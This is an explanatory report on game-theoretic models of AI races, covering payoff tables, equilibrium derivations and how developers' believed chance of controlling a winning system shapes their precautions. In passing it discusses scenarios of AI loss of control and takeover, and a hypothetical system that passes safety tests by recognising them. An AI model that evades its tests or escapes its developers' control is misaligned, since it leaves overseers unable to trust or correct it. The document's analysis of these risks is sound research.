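# Believed controllability in formal models of AI races

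## Background: how game theory describes an AI race

Formal models of AI races describe a contest in which several developers, either companies or states, each try to be first to build a very powerful AI system. A developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but it may then lose control of the system it builds. In the models, everyone loses if that happens, including the winner. Researchers use these models to find out when a race pushes developers into risks that none of them wants to take. The answer depends a good deal on believed controllability (q), the probability a developer assigns to the winner staying in control of its system.

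Formal models of AI races use mathematics from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. An older race has most of the features these models need to describe.

### The atomic bomb

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, illustrate their model with the wartime project to build a nuclear weapon. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of a handful of physicists working at Berkeley, asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat started that reaction and the reaction sustained itself, it might burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the story to Horgan in 1991 (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Robert Oppenheimer took the news to his superior, Arthur Compton.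 Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and later calculations by others at Los Alamos ruled it out in detail. Bethe said that Compton never saw these calculations and went on worrying.

Compton's view of the danger is known only at second hand. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had come out above roughly three in a million, and that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. The figure is doubtful. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that the Los Alamos analysis contains no probability, nor any result from which one could be derived, and Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Still, the remark has the right form, because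 it sets a probability of disaster above which one would rather let the enemy win.

The same question came up in Germany, where Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether fission could be "kept under control with absolute certainty" and getting no final answer. Hitler was not pleased, but according to Inside Science, Germany gave up on the bomb mostly for logistical reasons.

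The other belief concerned the rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Leó Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be developing nuclear weapons. *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb* (Lipscombe, 2019) recounts that *Newsweek* quoted Einstein in 1947 as saying he "would never have lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died in 1945.) The fear had some basis. The historian Mark Walker judges the two projects comparable until the summer of 1942, after which the Americans invested on a huge scale and the war wore down German research. There was concern about a rival in Germany too, where Heisenberg won support for his own work by arguing that the Americans were probably doing the same.

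A participant in a race needs beliefs about the danger of the technology and about the rival, and may act on them even when both are wrong. During the race to build the atomic bomb, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which was impossible, and that Germany would build a bomb first, though Germany never built a working reactor.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

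In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. When a strategy can lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Players in these models choose the strategy with the highest expected utility.

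This kind of arithmetic can show what Compton's threshold of three chances in a million implies. Suppose that stopping guaranteed a German bomb, and continuing guaranteed an American one unless the air caught fire. Someone who is indifferent between the two when the chance of fire is three in a million must regard the end of the world as about 330,000 times as bad as a German victory.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, models about the simplest possible AI race. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace (restraint) or to go faster and devote less to reducing risk (racing). The country that develops artificial general intelligence first receives the prize (W), and the other receives the losing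 payoff (L), the benefit of using what its rival has built. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the restrained country wins with a smaller probability, x. If either races, both bear an expected disaster cost, c.

Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative: a prize of 10, a losing payoff of 2, x equal to one quarter, and an expected disaster cost of 1. If both countries show restraint, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A country that races against a restrained rival wins three times in four and expects 7.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 7, while the rival expects 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 3. If both race, each expects 6 − 1 = 5. The table lists the row country's payoff first.

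| Disaster cost 1 | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Racing** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given choice by the other player. Here racing is the best response both to restraint (7 against 6) and to racing (5 against 3). This makes racing a dominant strategy, one that does better whatever the other side does. Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both showed restraint. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

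Real developers do not solve for equilibria, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suggest in *Racing to the Precipice* that they could reach one gradually. Each team cuts its precautions a little, the others respond by cutting theirs, and this continues until no team gains by cutting further.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to both racing. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each gains by betraying the other, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

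Now leave everything as it was but raise the expected disaster cost from 1 to 4.

| Disaster cost 4 | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Racing** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player now does better to show restraint if its rival does (6 rather than 4), but still does better to race if its rival races (2 rather than 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players show restraint and one in which both race, and neither player has a dominant strategy. Games with several equilibria are common. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather sit together than apart. Once both are in the same shop, whichever it is, neither wants to leave for the other shop alone.

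The second table is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. The first name comes from Rousseau's story of men hunting a deer, which they can catch only if everyone stays at his post. If a hare runs past, a man who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase it. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection to fear in the stag hunt and to both fear and greed in the prisoner's dilemma. In the tables, fear is what a country loses by holding back while the other races, which is 2 in both. Greed is what a country gains by racing while the other holds back, which is +1 in the first table and −2 in the second.

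In the RAND model, the type of game depends on how the disaster cost compares with (½ − x)(W − L), the extra expected prize from racing against a restrained rival. With these numbers the extra prize is 2, so a disaster cost below 2 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma and a cost above 2 makes it a stag hunt. If the cost is the chance of disaster times its size, and the size is 20, the first table corresponds to a 5 percent chance that racing ends in disaster and the second to a 20 percent chance. The game changes at 10 percent, so two countries with the same ambitions can be in either game, depending on how controllable they believe AI to be.

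An agreement to avoid a race needs penalties if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each party gains by cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement. In a stag hunt, it may be enough that each party can see the other keeping it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to superintelligence is a stag hunt. They reason that anyone who thinks such a system could overpower a rival's military must also think that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it.

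People's stated preferences are rarely enough to show which game they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer it. But players in both tables prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in whether a player would keep to the pause once the others had paused.

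Not every race is a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice is dominant in every round, and two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones if the final risk is ignored. Game theorists call this deadlock. Mutual safety gives the higher total payoff only when the maximum accumulated risk exceeds about 13 percent.

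### Safety against speed

All of this assumes that precautions slow development. Tests and staged releases take time, and safety work uses people and computers that could be doing something else. Roussel and colleagues call safety a tax on capability, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the phrase "alignment tax". The assumption is plausible but can fail. Abraham and colleagues mention a case in which haste causes small accidents, the public turns against the technology, and the hasty developer loses part of its advantage.

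A developer working alone would keep improving safety until further improvement was no longer worth the delay. With a rival, delay may also mean losing the prize, which goes mostly to one side. Roussel and colleagues describe loss of control, by contrast, as a "public cost". Unlike nuclear weapons, they say, an uncontrolled system threatens its developer as well as the rival.

In every cell of the tables, the two payoffs add up to 12, minus twice the disaster cost if anyone races. Racing doesn't enlarge the prize, but it changes how the prize is divided and puts both countries at risk. Yet in the first table, a country that races alone gains 1, because it takes most of the prize and counts only its own half of the harm, while the other country loses 3. Economists call the uncounted half an externality, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a separate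 component of the pressure to race, alongside discounting of the future and the contest for the prize.

A second, less obvious consequence is that when the rival is already racing, a country bears the disaster cost whatever it does. The cost is the same for both of the country's options and cancels out when they are compared, so fear stays at 2 in both tables however bad the disaster is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* bases its account of the race on this kind of cancellation.

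### The models and their limits

Economists were modelling patent races by the late 1970s, but in those races no invention could ruin all the competitors at once. Armstrong and colleagues added that possibility in 2013, in a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that the team with the better performance need not win. The RAND report and *Strategic Preemption* followed in 2025, and the second of these is about deploying before a rival can. In 2026 Roussel and colleagues asked when a moratorium serves a state's own interest, and two papers by Fudenberg and Koh modelled the race in continuous time. In *Racing to Ruin*, much as in the tables, a firm keeps developing at low risk whatever its rival does, but at high risk it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. In *Cooperating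 against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own pace.

Models this small show which choices are stable if the players value the outcomes in a certain way and hold certain beliefs about the danger. Spelling out these conditions is useful because the claim that a race is inevitable also depends on conditions, which people usually leave out. But the models cannot supply the payoffs or the probabilities, and where there are two equilibria, they do not predict which one the players will reach.

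The results also depend on assumptions that look like details. Abraham and colleagues apply the full disaster cost as soon as either country races, even if the restrained country wins. If the danger instead arises only when a racing country wins, then with the same prize and odds, restraint becomes the best response even to a racing rival once the disaster cost exceeds 8, equivalent to a 40 percent chance of a disaster of size 20. The cost no longer cancels out of the choice between racing and restraint, because a country that holds back sometimes wins and so lowers the risk. Roussel and colleagues tie the danger to the winner's precautions, and accordingly find a region, absent from the RAND model, where both states pause without needing to trust each other.

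The most awkward simplification is in how the models treat belief, because so much depends on it. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same assessment of the risk. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. Yet even people on the same side can disagree about a risk, as Bethe and Compton did during the bomb project over whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

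## What believed controllability means and where each model puts it

Believed controllability (q) is the probability a developer assigns to the winner of an AI race staying in control of the system it builds. Because q is conditional on somebody winning, a developer who expects no such system for fifty years can still put q at 0.9 or at 0.1.

In the race models, staying in control means that the winner directs the system and so collects the prize. If control is lost, nobody directs the winning system and every party suffers. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on the subject for rarely defining control. Most of the definitions they survey describe loss of control in terms of the system, which either escapes the constraints of human oversight or operates outside human control. They define control more widely, as the ability to set attainable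 goals and reliably achieve them, so a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook has only part of it. The race models use the narrower sense, but the wider one matters in some awkward cases.

### Default and attainable control

A developer's belief usually depends on how careful the winner is. A simple way to write this is

q = f + (k − f)s

where s is the winner's level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Default control (f) is the believed chance of control with no precautions at all. Someone who thinks that a system built purely for capability would still follow its maker's instructions six times in ten has an f of 0.6. Attainable control (k) is the believed chance with full precautions. Someone who fears that a system could pass every known test by recognising the tests, and who gives this a probability of one in five, has a k of 0.8. A developer who holds both beliefs and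 takes half of the possible precautions arrives at a q of 0.7.

The difference k − f is how much full precautions add to q. For the atmosphere question it was about zero, since how nitrogen behaved did not depend on how carefully anyone assembled the bomb. Bethe's calculations changed what the physicists believed without making the bomb safer. So q can rise because a team takes more precautions, which raises s, or because it learns something, which changes f or k.

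Some supporters of racing think progress in AI itself raises k. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, though they reject racing. The argument is that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, may need highly capable systems, both to study and to do the research. If so, slowing AI progress would also slow the work that makes control possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would instead make safety research less likely to succeed.

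The straight line in the formula is a simplification. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the chance that a system is aligned after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, the chance is 39 percent after one year, 63 percent after two and 86 percent after four, so each further year adds less.

Armstrong and colleagues simplify further by using s for both a team's precautions and its chance of success, which amounts to setting f at 0 and k at 1. Teams in their model are therefore certain to lose control if they take no precautions and certain to keep it if they take all of them. Few people hold either belief about real AI systems, and a team with a different f or k may take more or fewer precautions.

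### Quantities that are easy to mistake for it

A developer chooses its precautions, and q is its belief about what they will achieve. If two developers both set s at 0.5, one with an f of 0.6 and a k of 1 has a q of 0.8, while one with an f of 0 and a k of 0.4 has a q of 0.2. An observer who saw only their safety budgets would think them equally confident.

The disaster cost (D) is how bad losing control would be, and q is the probability of not losing it. Abraham and colleagues combine the two into one expected cost, c, which loses information because a c of 1 could stand for a 5 percent chance of losing 20 or a 0.1 percent chance of losing 1,000. Their c also covers misuse of AI and conflict between great powers, neither of which requires anyone to lose control of a system.

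Combining them also hides an effect on the prize. In the RAND model, the winner collects the whole prize and then pays c. In Roussel and colleagues' model and in *Strategic Preemption*, the winner collects the prize only if the system turns out safe, so the value of having won is

qW − (1 − q)D

where W is the prize. With a prize of 10, a disaster cost of 20 and a q of 0.9, this comes to 7. If the disaster becomes twice as bad, it falls to 5. If the disaster becomes twice as likely, it falls to 4, because the winner is also less likely to get the prize.

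Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI, their C, is rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. But someone who signs a letter about extinction may have come to think extinction more likely without thinking it any worse. In their model, that change belongs in s, which they hold at 0.85 for a racing state.

Precautions raise a state's chance of controlling its system but lower its chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues define a state's performance as its capability minus its precautions. A parameter called decisiveness (m) sets how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Suppose m is 2 and two equally capable states choose precautions of 0.8 and 0.5. The state that chooses 0.8 wins 35 percent of the time and would control its system in 80 percent of those cases, so its chance of winning and staying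 in control is 28 percent.

Finally, q may be wrong. A team that puts q at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6 will choose its precautions as if the risk were one in ten, while everyone faces a risk of four in ten. Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot represent this, because the same s guides a team's choice and determines the probability of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, both firms know the true danger. The paper uses an imaginary firm with a mistaken belief as a benchmark, but that belief is about what the firm's rival will do next.

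### Whose belief it is

The winner in the definition of q may be the developer itself or a rival, and a developer may not trust both equally. In the example with two states, the careful state believes the chance of control is 0.8 for its own system and 0.5 for its rival's. Averaging these, weighted by each side's chance of winning, gives a q of 0.61 for the race as a whole. The careful state needs all three numbers. It uses the 0.8 to judge what a victory would be worth and the 0.5 to judge what to fear from a defeat.

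Many models, including the one in the RAND report, simplify by assuming that everyone holds the same belief. This assumption is stronger than it may look. Two governments could each put q at 0.5 while supposing that the other puts it at 0.9. Each would then expect the other to race, even though they agree about the danger. For a shared belief to reassure them, each must know that the other holds it, know that the other knows this too, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Abraham and colleagues want countries to base their coordination on it.

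### From danger to prize

A common argument for racing starts from how dangerous the technology is:

1. The system could overpower everyone.
2. Whoever directs the system would hold that power.
3. The winner of the race can direct the system.
4. So the race is worth winning.

People who make the argument often leave out the premise that the winner can direct the system. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", which doesn't mention whether the leader can control the technology. *Strategic Preemption* puts the premise in parentheses, saying that AGI "(aligned with the Leader)" will bring absolute domination.

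Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. The second assumption covers what follows from controlling AGI, but none of the four is that the winner will manage to control it. The paper discusses the danger of an AI takeover separately, noting that many advocates of racing admit it and that AI companies commonly respond by promising to solve alignment first.

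Only the premise that the winner can direct the system is about believed controllability. The premise that the system could overpower everyone affects the size of both the prize and the disaster, and the premise about what its director would gain affects the prize and the losing payoff. A developer could fully accept both of these premises and still have a q close to zero, in which case winning is worth about −D, however large the prize.

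In practice, developers hold the premise to different degrees, which q measures. With a prize of 10 and a disaster cost of 20, winning is worth 7 to a developer with a q of 0.9 and −5 to one with a q of 0.5. If the system becomes more powerful, so that both the prize and the disaster cost double, winning is worth 14 to the first developer and −10 to the second. A speech about how powerful AI will be should therefore make some listeners more eager to build it and others more reluctant, even if they all believe it.

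For Katzke and Futerman, the power of superintelligence is therefore also a reason not to race for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists two risks familiar from earlier arms races: the United States could lose, or it could provoke a war. The third is that "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses". In this scenario, superintelligence is as powerful as the case for racing assumes, but humans do not control it.

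A country that doesn't expect to control the system might still race to keep its enemy from having such a weapon, but only if it believes the enemy could control it. If the enemy can't control the system either, winning gives it no weapon, and the danger is the disaster an uncontrolled system would cause. This argument for racing therefore requires believing that the enemy's engineers could control the system even though one's own could not, which is possible but is not what advocates of racing usually have in mind.

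Some reasons to develop AI don't depend on the premise of controllability. One version of Abraham and colleagues' model, with repeated rounds, includes returns that countries earn from ordinary progress before AGI arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise accept that AI could bring large benefits without letting anyone dominate others. A company can make money this year from systems it controls. That justifies building those systems, but it doesn't make the last and most dangerous one worth racing to build.

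### Awkward cases

If a system obeys its maker perfectly but competitors build an equally good one six months later, then q was 1, but the race was still hardly worth winning because the advantage didn't last. A lasting advantage is part of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of AGI could completely dominate the others, and someone can share that doubt while being entirely confident about control.

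If nobody directs an AI system but it does good, the outcome doesn't count towards q, because the winner hasn't stayed in control, but it isn't a disaster either. Chin and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since they think humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The race models don't include this outcome. If a developer puts the chance of control at 0.7, of a benign uncontrolled system at 0.1 and of disaster at 0.2, then counting the whole remaining 0.3 as disaster overstates the chance of disaster by half. *Strategic Preemption* partly avoids the problem because it uses the probability that the system is aligned, and a system could be aligned without anyone being able to give it orders. For the same reason, its probability is not quite q.

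In the reverse case, the winner keeps control and uses it to oppress everybody else. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative to who holds it, so one group can have it while another has lost it. Such a victory may be a catastrophe for the losers, but it still counts as control in the models, where the harm appears in the losing payoff or in enmity (e), the measure of how bad a rival's controlled victory is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower version, in which every AI system follows its user's intentions but competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI until society no longer responds to them. Each developer could still have been right to put q near 1, because q covers only the winner's control of one system, not humanity's control of its future.

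A developer may trust its own control of AI more than its rival's. *Strategic Preemption* represents these beliefs with two probabilities, π_self and π_rival, and defines the "saviour premium" as the difference between them multiplied by the disaster cost. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and a disaster cost of 20, the premium is 6. The premium gives the developer an extra reason to deploy first, based only on its own estimates. The rival may hold the same two estimates the other way round, and both developers can act on their estimates even though they can't both be right.

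When a developer's public statements differ from its private belief, q is the private belief, because that is what the developer acts on. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that privately finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. The laboratory can keep quiet but cannot lie, because a warning has to include evidence that anyone can verify. A warning helps others prepare, but it may also lead a rival to infer that the laboratory is ahead and to speed up. The laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from that. They keep quiet more often when a warning could provoke a rival, so silence is poor evidence that a developer thinks its system is safe.

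Listeners may also discount a warning. Ding recalls that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The chief executive of its competitor OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

### Where to find the belief in each model

The models use different symbols for the belief, and λ means different things in different models. In *Strategic Preemption*, λ is the speed at which safety research succeeds, so a higher λ is better. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, λ is the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time while development continues. Their model has no finish line after which the winner keeps or loses control, so the closest equivalent to q is the chance of getting through a period of development without disaster. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year, that chance is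 e^(−0.3), or 74 percent, over three years.

| Model | Where the belief is | Default and attainable control | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | s, both the precautions and the chance of success | f = 0, k = 1 | The same for all teams |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | s, the chance that the winner implements the technology safely (their k is performance) | f = 0, k = 1 | The same for both states |
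| Abraham and colleagues | Inside c, the shared cost if either country races | No separate probability; c is zero if both show restraint | The same for both countries |
| Roussel and colleagues | s, the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe; C is how bad a catastrophe is | 0.85 when racing, 1 when pausing | The same for both states |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | π, the chance that the system is aligned | Starts at 0 and approaches 1 with research time | Shared at first, then split into π_self and π_rival |
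| Fudenberg and Koh | λ, the hazard rate at the current frontier of the technology | No precautions except stopping | Known to both firms |

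## How much care racing teams take

Armstrong and colleagues published the oldest AI race model in *AI & Society* in 2016, three years after their report. It is also the simplest model in which a team chooses how careful to be. It explains why teams that all fear a disaster may still choose precautions that leave a disaster likely. With a small change, the model also shows how their belief in control affects that choice.

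### The model

A group of n teams competes to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it would progress with its talent, money and computers if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ and is independent of the other teams' capabilities. Each team then chooses its level of precautions, s. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

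The risk of disaster then depends on the winner's precautions. With probability s the AI works and the winner controls it, and with probability 1 − s there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and its AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity (e) of 0.4 means a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the possibility that teams hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

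Subtracting precautions from capability puts both on one scale, on which full precautions lower a team's score by one point. The capability spread, μ, therefore measures how much teams' abilities can differ relative to what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. If μ is 5, the weakest possible team would still be behind in that situation.

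The simplest version of the model is the one with no information, in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. This sounds odd, but in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the real situation. Research groups knew what people and money they had, but not how hard AI would be or which approach would get there. (Private and public information change the answer.)

### Finding the equilibrium

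The teams in this version are identical, so there should be an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find it, suppose one team considers cutting its precautions by a tiny amount, ε.

1. The cut raises the team's score by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, and the chance of that is ε/μ.
2. With a win the team expects s, and with a loss (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/μ.
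3. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and now its AI is less likely to work, by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the team gains nothing by cutting further or by adding precautions, so the gain equals the cost, es/μ = 1/n.

Rearranging gives

s = μ/(en)

with s equal to 1 whenever the right-hand side is larger than that. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

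The first step does not include n because adding rivals has two effects that cancel exactly when all capabilities are equally likely. There are more teams that might be just ahead, but overtaking one of them is less likely to be enough to win.

A team's gain from cutting precautions is proportional to s, because winning is worth more when the AI is likely to work. So the safer the race is, the more each team is tempted to take slightly less care than the others. If all teams started with full precautions, they would cut them until the prize was so doubtful that they were no longer tempted to cut further.

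For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a capability spread of 1, the formula gives an s of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time and each team expects a payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, there would be no disasters and each would still win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the race leaves both teams worse off and gives neither an advantage over the other.

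### Capability spread, enmity and the number of teams

A larger capability spread, μ, makes teams more careful, because a small cut in safety is then less likely to decide the race. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 75 percent if μ is 0.5, 50 percent if μ is 1, and zero if μ is 2 or more. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

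Enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival succeeds, makes teams less careful. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it can be high because the competitors are already enemies or because the technology is so powerful that coming second is dangerous. They think even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners in a race to build a new fighter jet, because losing that race by itself changes little.

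Sharing the prize also lowers enmity. Bova and Müller's group at Modeling Cooperation, a research organisation, studied a windfall clause, a commitment by AI firms to give away a large part of any enormous profits. Suppose the two firms in the example agree that the winner will donate half the prize, and each values the donated half at 60 percent of what keeping it would be worth. Victory is now worth 0.8 and defeat 0.3, instead of 1 and 0. With less to gain from winning, the firms raise their precautions from 0.5 to 0.8. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even though the winner gives away half the prize. The clause has to bind every competitor, so Bova and colleagues suggest that it take effect only once all of them have signed.

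Each team has less reason to take precautions when more teams are racing, because its precautions are less likely to be the ones that matter. In a field of five, that chance is only one in five. When μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five.

Newer models built on different assumptions mostly give the same result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and find that splitting the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on their number. If every extra laboratory adds its own danger, each may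 slow down as the field grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

### Doubt about attainable control

So far, the chance of control has been s, with default control (f) at 0 and attainable control (k) at 1, and teams cannot stay out of the race. The illustration below, which was worked out for this report and is not a published result, shows what happens if teams believe something else about control. The only change to the model is that the chance of control is now q = f + (k − f)s, with the same f and k for all teams.

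The derivation needs two changes. Winning rather than losing is now worth eq, so the gain from a small cut is ε × eq/μ. And since a cut of ε lowers the chance of control by only (k − f)ε, its cost is ε(k − f)/n. Setting the two equal gives

q = (k − f)μ/(en)

where q can't fall below f or rise above k. The precautions that produce this q are

s = μ/(en) − f/(k − f)

again kept between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that teams believe control is impossible without precautions, so that f is 0. The second formula then reduces to s = μ/(en), the same as before, which does not depend on k. Teams therefore take the same care however much they doubt that full precautions would work.

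A developer who learns that the best available methods fail four times in ten does not become more careful in this model. When k falls from 1 to 0.6, victory is worth 40 percent less, which makes cutting precautions less tempting. Precautions also add 40 percent less control, so a team loses less by cutting them. These effects cancel out, so s doesn't change. In the example with two teams and μ and e at 1, precautions stay at 0.5 even though the teams know that the chance of control has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 70 percent.

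If f is above zero, doubt about attainable control makes teams less careful. With an f of 0.2, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 reduces precautions from 0.25 to zero and raises the probability of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. Part of the value of winning comes from default control, which lowering k doesn't affect. What teams gain by cutting precautions therefore falls by less than what they lose by cutting them.

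In this model, convincing developers that their safety methods are weak doesn't by itself make them more careful. They would need another way to act on that belief, such as stopping.

### Confidence in default control

The table shows what happens as teams expect different amounts of control without precautions. It assumes they are sure that full precautions work (k = 1). There are still two teams, and μ and e are both 1. The last column gives the probability of disaster if the teams are wrong and true control without precautions is zero.

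| Believed default control (f) | Precautions (s) | Disaster if the belief is true | Disaster if true default control is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60% | 75% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 100% |

Believing in default control makes teams take fewer precautions, because winning looks more valuable and each precaution seems to add less. Once f reaches one third, they take none.

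The third column is surprising because disaster is more likely than in the first row until f passes one half, even though the teams are right that AI is easier to control. Up to one third, where the risk peaks, the teams give up more safety than the easier technology provides. Beyond one third, they have no precautions left to drop, so any further increase in f makes the race safer. At an f of 0.6, the probability of disaster is 40 percent, a little lower than in the first row.

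In the last column, teams make the same choices, but f is really zero. Teams that believe f is 0.2 face a 75 percent chance of disaster and think it is 60 percent. Teams that believe f is 0.6 think the chance is 40 percent, when disaster is certain. If they had known that f was zero, they would have kept their precautions at 0.5 and faced a 50 percent chance in both cases.

A race's apparent safety can depend on the teams' pessimism. If μ is 2 instead of 1, teams with an f of 0 take full precautions and there are no disasters. If the same teams come to believe, correctly, that f is 0.5, they take no precautions, and half of their races end in disaster.

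One confident team is enough to cause much of this damage. In one example, μ is again 1, one team believes f is 0.6, its rival believes f is 0, and each correctly anticipates what the other will do. The confident team takes no precautions. Knowing this, the cautious team cuts its own precautions from 0.5 to one third, and still loses 78 percent of the time. If the cautious team is right about default control, the probability of disaster is 93 percent, compared with 50 percent when both teams are cautious. The team that worries least tends to win, so the winner is likely to be more confident than the average developer.

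### When safety research doesn't make the race safer

When teams take some precautions but not all of them, the formula for q contains only the difference between k and f. A discovery that raises k and f by the same amount therefore does not change the chance of control. Suppose f is 0 and k is 0.8, and new research then adds 0.2 to the chance of control at every level of precautions. Before the discovery, the two teams take precautions of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. Afterwards, they take precautions of 0.25, and the probability of disaster is still 60 percent.

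Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, though not all, AI systems and tell every company and government about it. Some years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as ever. The article attributes this to risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Risk compensation usually offsets only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but among competing companies it may offset all of the benefit of safer technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a similar result in a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. As long as competitors are avoiding the riskiest versions, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those versions safer.

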